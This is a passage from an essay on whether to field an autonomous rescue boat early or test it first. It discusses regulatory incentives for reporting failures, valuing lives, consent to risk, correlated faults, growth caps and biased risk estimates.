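The people best placed to notice a failure may lose money by reporting it. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) modelled a product that can be either good or harmful. Its maker can test it before release, and everyone keeps learning about it afterwards. A planner who cared about everyone affected would withdraw the product once the evidence became bad enough. An unregulated company that earned the same profit whether the product was good or harmful would release it immediately and never withdraw it.

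The company in that model cannot hide what it learns, but a real company can in effect do so by not investigating possible harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that can spend part of its resources on such investigation, which leaves less for developing the product. If the regulator would allow the product anyway, and proof of harm would only lead to a fine, the company has no reason to investigate.

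The company does have a reason to help produce evidence about harm if the regulator may ban a product whose harm is unknown, provided that the fines for a known harm leave the company some profit. The evidence can then prevent an unnecessary ban. For example, if a coast guard keeps its boat out of heavy seas until there is evidence that it works there, the builder can gain by helping to produce that evidence. Once the boat is in use everywhere, new evidence can only cost the builder money.

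Figueroa and colleagues mainly studied products that nobody can easily change once the harm is known, such as asbestos. A boat builder can often repair a fault, so the coast guard could also encourage honesty by paying for repairs to faults the builder reports and charging the builder for faults it concealed. The coast guard should also have its own staff count the failures, because their pay does not depend on the next order.

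### Other stakes

Besides lives, officials have to consider the injuries and damage to boats that failures cause, and the cost of tests. They can include many of these by giving them a price. At $7.5 million a life, the value Rohlfs and Sullivan used for armoured trucks, a heavy-sea test worth 16.8 lives is worth $126 million, so the test would have to be extraordinarily expensive before its cost changed the decision.

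Some things at stake can't sensibly be valued in money, such as a family's wish to know why a boat ran over their son. Officials can list these beside the total and ask whether any of them would reverse the ranking of the options. In a war, they must also decide whose lives to count. A calculation for an autonomous weapon that counted only the lives of the soldiers it protects would favour early fielding even if the weapon often killed civilians.

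Many people also think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save him. An official who agrees can give more weight to deaths the boat causes than to drownings it fails to prevent. If each death the boat causes counts double, the boat is still worth using in calm seas. In heavy seas, the yearly score becomes 12 for a sound boat and −100 for a fragile one. The time allowed for withdrawing a fragile boat then falls from 5.6 months to 1.7 months. Fielding everywhere could still be the best option, but only if the coast guard could detect a fragile boat much faster.

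### People who did not agree to the risk

An average can hide who takes the risk and who gets the benefit. Suppose each mission involves one swimmer. On the first day of fielding everywhere, the boat raises a swimmer's chance of rescue in heavy seas by 10 percentage points but has a 10.4 per cent chance of killing them (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.30). The earliest swimmers are therefore slightly worse off on average, and nobody has asked whether they accept the risk. Once officials have withdrawn any fragile boat, later swimmers in heavy seas gain an average of 5.6 percentage points.

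Philosophers disagree about when this is acceptable. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The boat easily meets this condition in calm seas, where each swimmer is ten times as likely to be saved by it as to be killed by it. In heavy seas, the first swimmers could fairly object that the system works to other people's advantage.

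The best reply is to judge the policy largely by how it changes each person's chances before anyone knows whom it will harm, an approach Johann Frick defended in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Somebody who lives on the coast does not know whether he will need rescuing in the first month or the second year. If the coast guard would withdraw a fragile boat quickly, early fielding improves his chances over the two years as a whole, so he has a reason to accept it.

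This reply works less well when the same people take most of the risk. Fishermen go out in rough water far more often than holidaymakers, and a crew that plans to retire after the first winter would share the risk but miss most of the benefit. The coast guard cannot ask people for consent while they are drowning, but it can ask fishermen and sailing clubs beforehand. Krebs and colleagues similarly recommend that drug regulators consult the patients who may benefit about how much risk is acceptable.

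They also think regulators may reasonably seek risk when existing treatments have failed a patient, and a swimmer whom no crewed boat can reach is in much the same position. But in their example of a risk-seeking regulator, a year of health counts for more when it comes from a treatment with less certain effects. A coast guard that scored boats this way could raise a boat's score by learning less about it. It would be better to tell fishermen how uncertain the boat's failure rate is and ask whether they want it to come when no other rescue is possible.

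### Faults that strike every boat at once

The calculation treats failures as separate events, so officials can learn from the first few. But a shared software fault, such as one introduced by an update, could make every boat fail on the same night. A stopping rule would not help then, because the coast guard would have no early failures to learn from.

Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that 40 boats fail together in one storm and kill 40 people. This lowers the expected total by only 0.4 lives, too little to change the ranking. Officials may still reasonably treat this risk as worse than 0.4 ordinary deaths, because the coast guard would have no working boats the next morning. They can include the rescues it would then miss in the calculation. If they also consider 40 deaths at once worse than 40 separate deaths, they need a measure other than expected lives. *On the Value of Information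 Across Decision Problems* describes two that analysts use for people who care about risk: the increase in expected utility, a score that can give extra weight to very bad outcomes, and the most that the decision-maker should pay for the information.

Another response is to limit how quickly the fleet grows. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) studied a company that learns about a technology both by using it more widely and by waiting. The company may gain more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffer less if it turns out badly. They proved that, whatever the company privately learns, the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast use can grow and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives.

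The proof assumes that nobody can reduce the use of the technology once it has spread. A coast guard can call its autonomous boats back to harbour in a night, so it needs a cap less than the model implies. The assumption fits better if the coast guard has already sold its crewed boats and dismissed their crews.

A slow start also gives only limited protection against a frequent fault. If officials need six failures to recognise a fragile boat, a small fleet delays those failures but does not prevent them. A cap helps most when a fault strikes every boat at once, or when officials are slow to act on the failures they have counted.

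### Failures that end a programme

The calculation also assumes that a coast guard with a fragile boat would keep using it in calm seas, where it saves 14.4 lives a year. The government might instead cancel the whole programme after several deaths. If it always did so when the boat proved fragile, fielding everywhere would save an average of 42.6 − 7.7*t* lives, which is less than the 45.6 from testing first, however quickly officials recognised the fault. If recognition took 1.2 months, a 54 per cent chance of cancellation would make fielding everywhere no better than testing first.

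Supporters of speed can reply that delay also ends programmes, because budgets run out and sponsors move to other jobs. They can add that even a sound boat used everywhere would kill between five and six people a year, so testing first cannot prevent every public failure. The coast guard could prepare the public by publishing, before the first mission, how many deaths it expects the boat to cause and to prevent. An early death would then be less likely to look like proof that officials had misled everyone.

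Fear of cancellation can also tempt officials to hide failures. This would make them slower to withdraw a fragile boat, and early fielding is worthwhile only if fragile boats are withdrawn quickly.

### Officials who want a particular answer

The chance that the design is fragile is a guess, and the person making it may have an interest in the result. A programme manager with a deadline might say 10 per cent, while a safety officer who would be blamed for a death might say 60. At 10 per cent, officials have 21.6 months to recognise a fragile boat, and at 60 per cent they have 1.6. Both people could be sincere, and nobody could prove either wrong before the test.

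Officials who refuse to put a number on the chance that the boat is fragile are still guessing, and nobody else can check an unstated guess. That is a reason to do the calculation, even though critics could conclude that it only makes a prejudice look precise. Officials can also make the decision depend less on that number. Using the boat on calm days during the test saves more lives than keeping it in harbour, whatever the chance that it is fragile. The manager and the safety officer both put that chance above 9 per cent, so both should prefer testing first to fielding everywhere without correction. They only have to settle whether the coast guard could withdraw a fragile boat from heavy seas in time.

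That question is easier to check than the original guess. An outside reviewer can look up how long the coast guard has taken to withdraw faulty equipment, and can hide a few invented failures in the boat's logs to see whether anyone reports them. If the coast guard has usually taken four months, early fielding in heavy seas would be reasonable at the original estimate of 30 per cent, but not at an estimate above about 38 per cent. The reviewer should also ask several people separately for their estimates, before they know which answer the manager wants, and later compare them with the test results.
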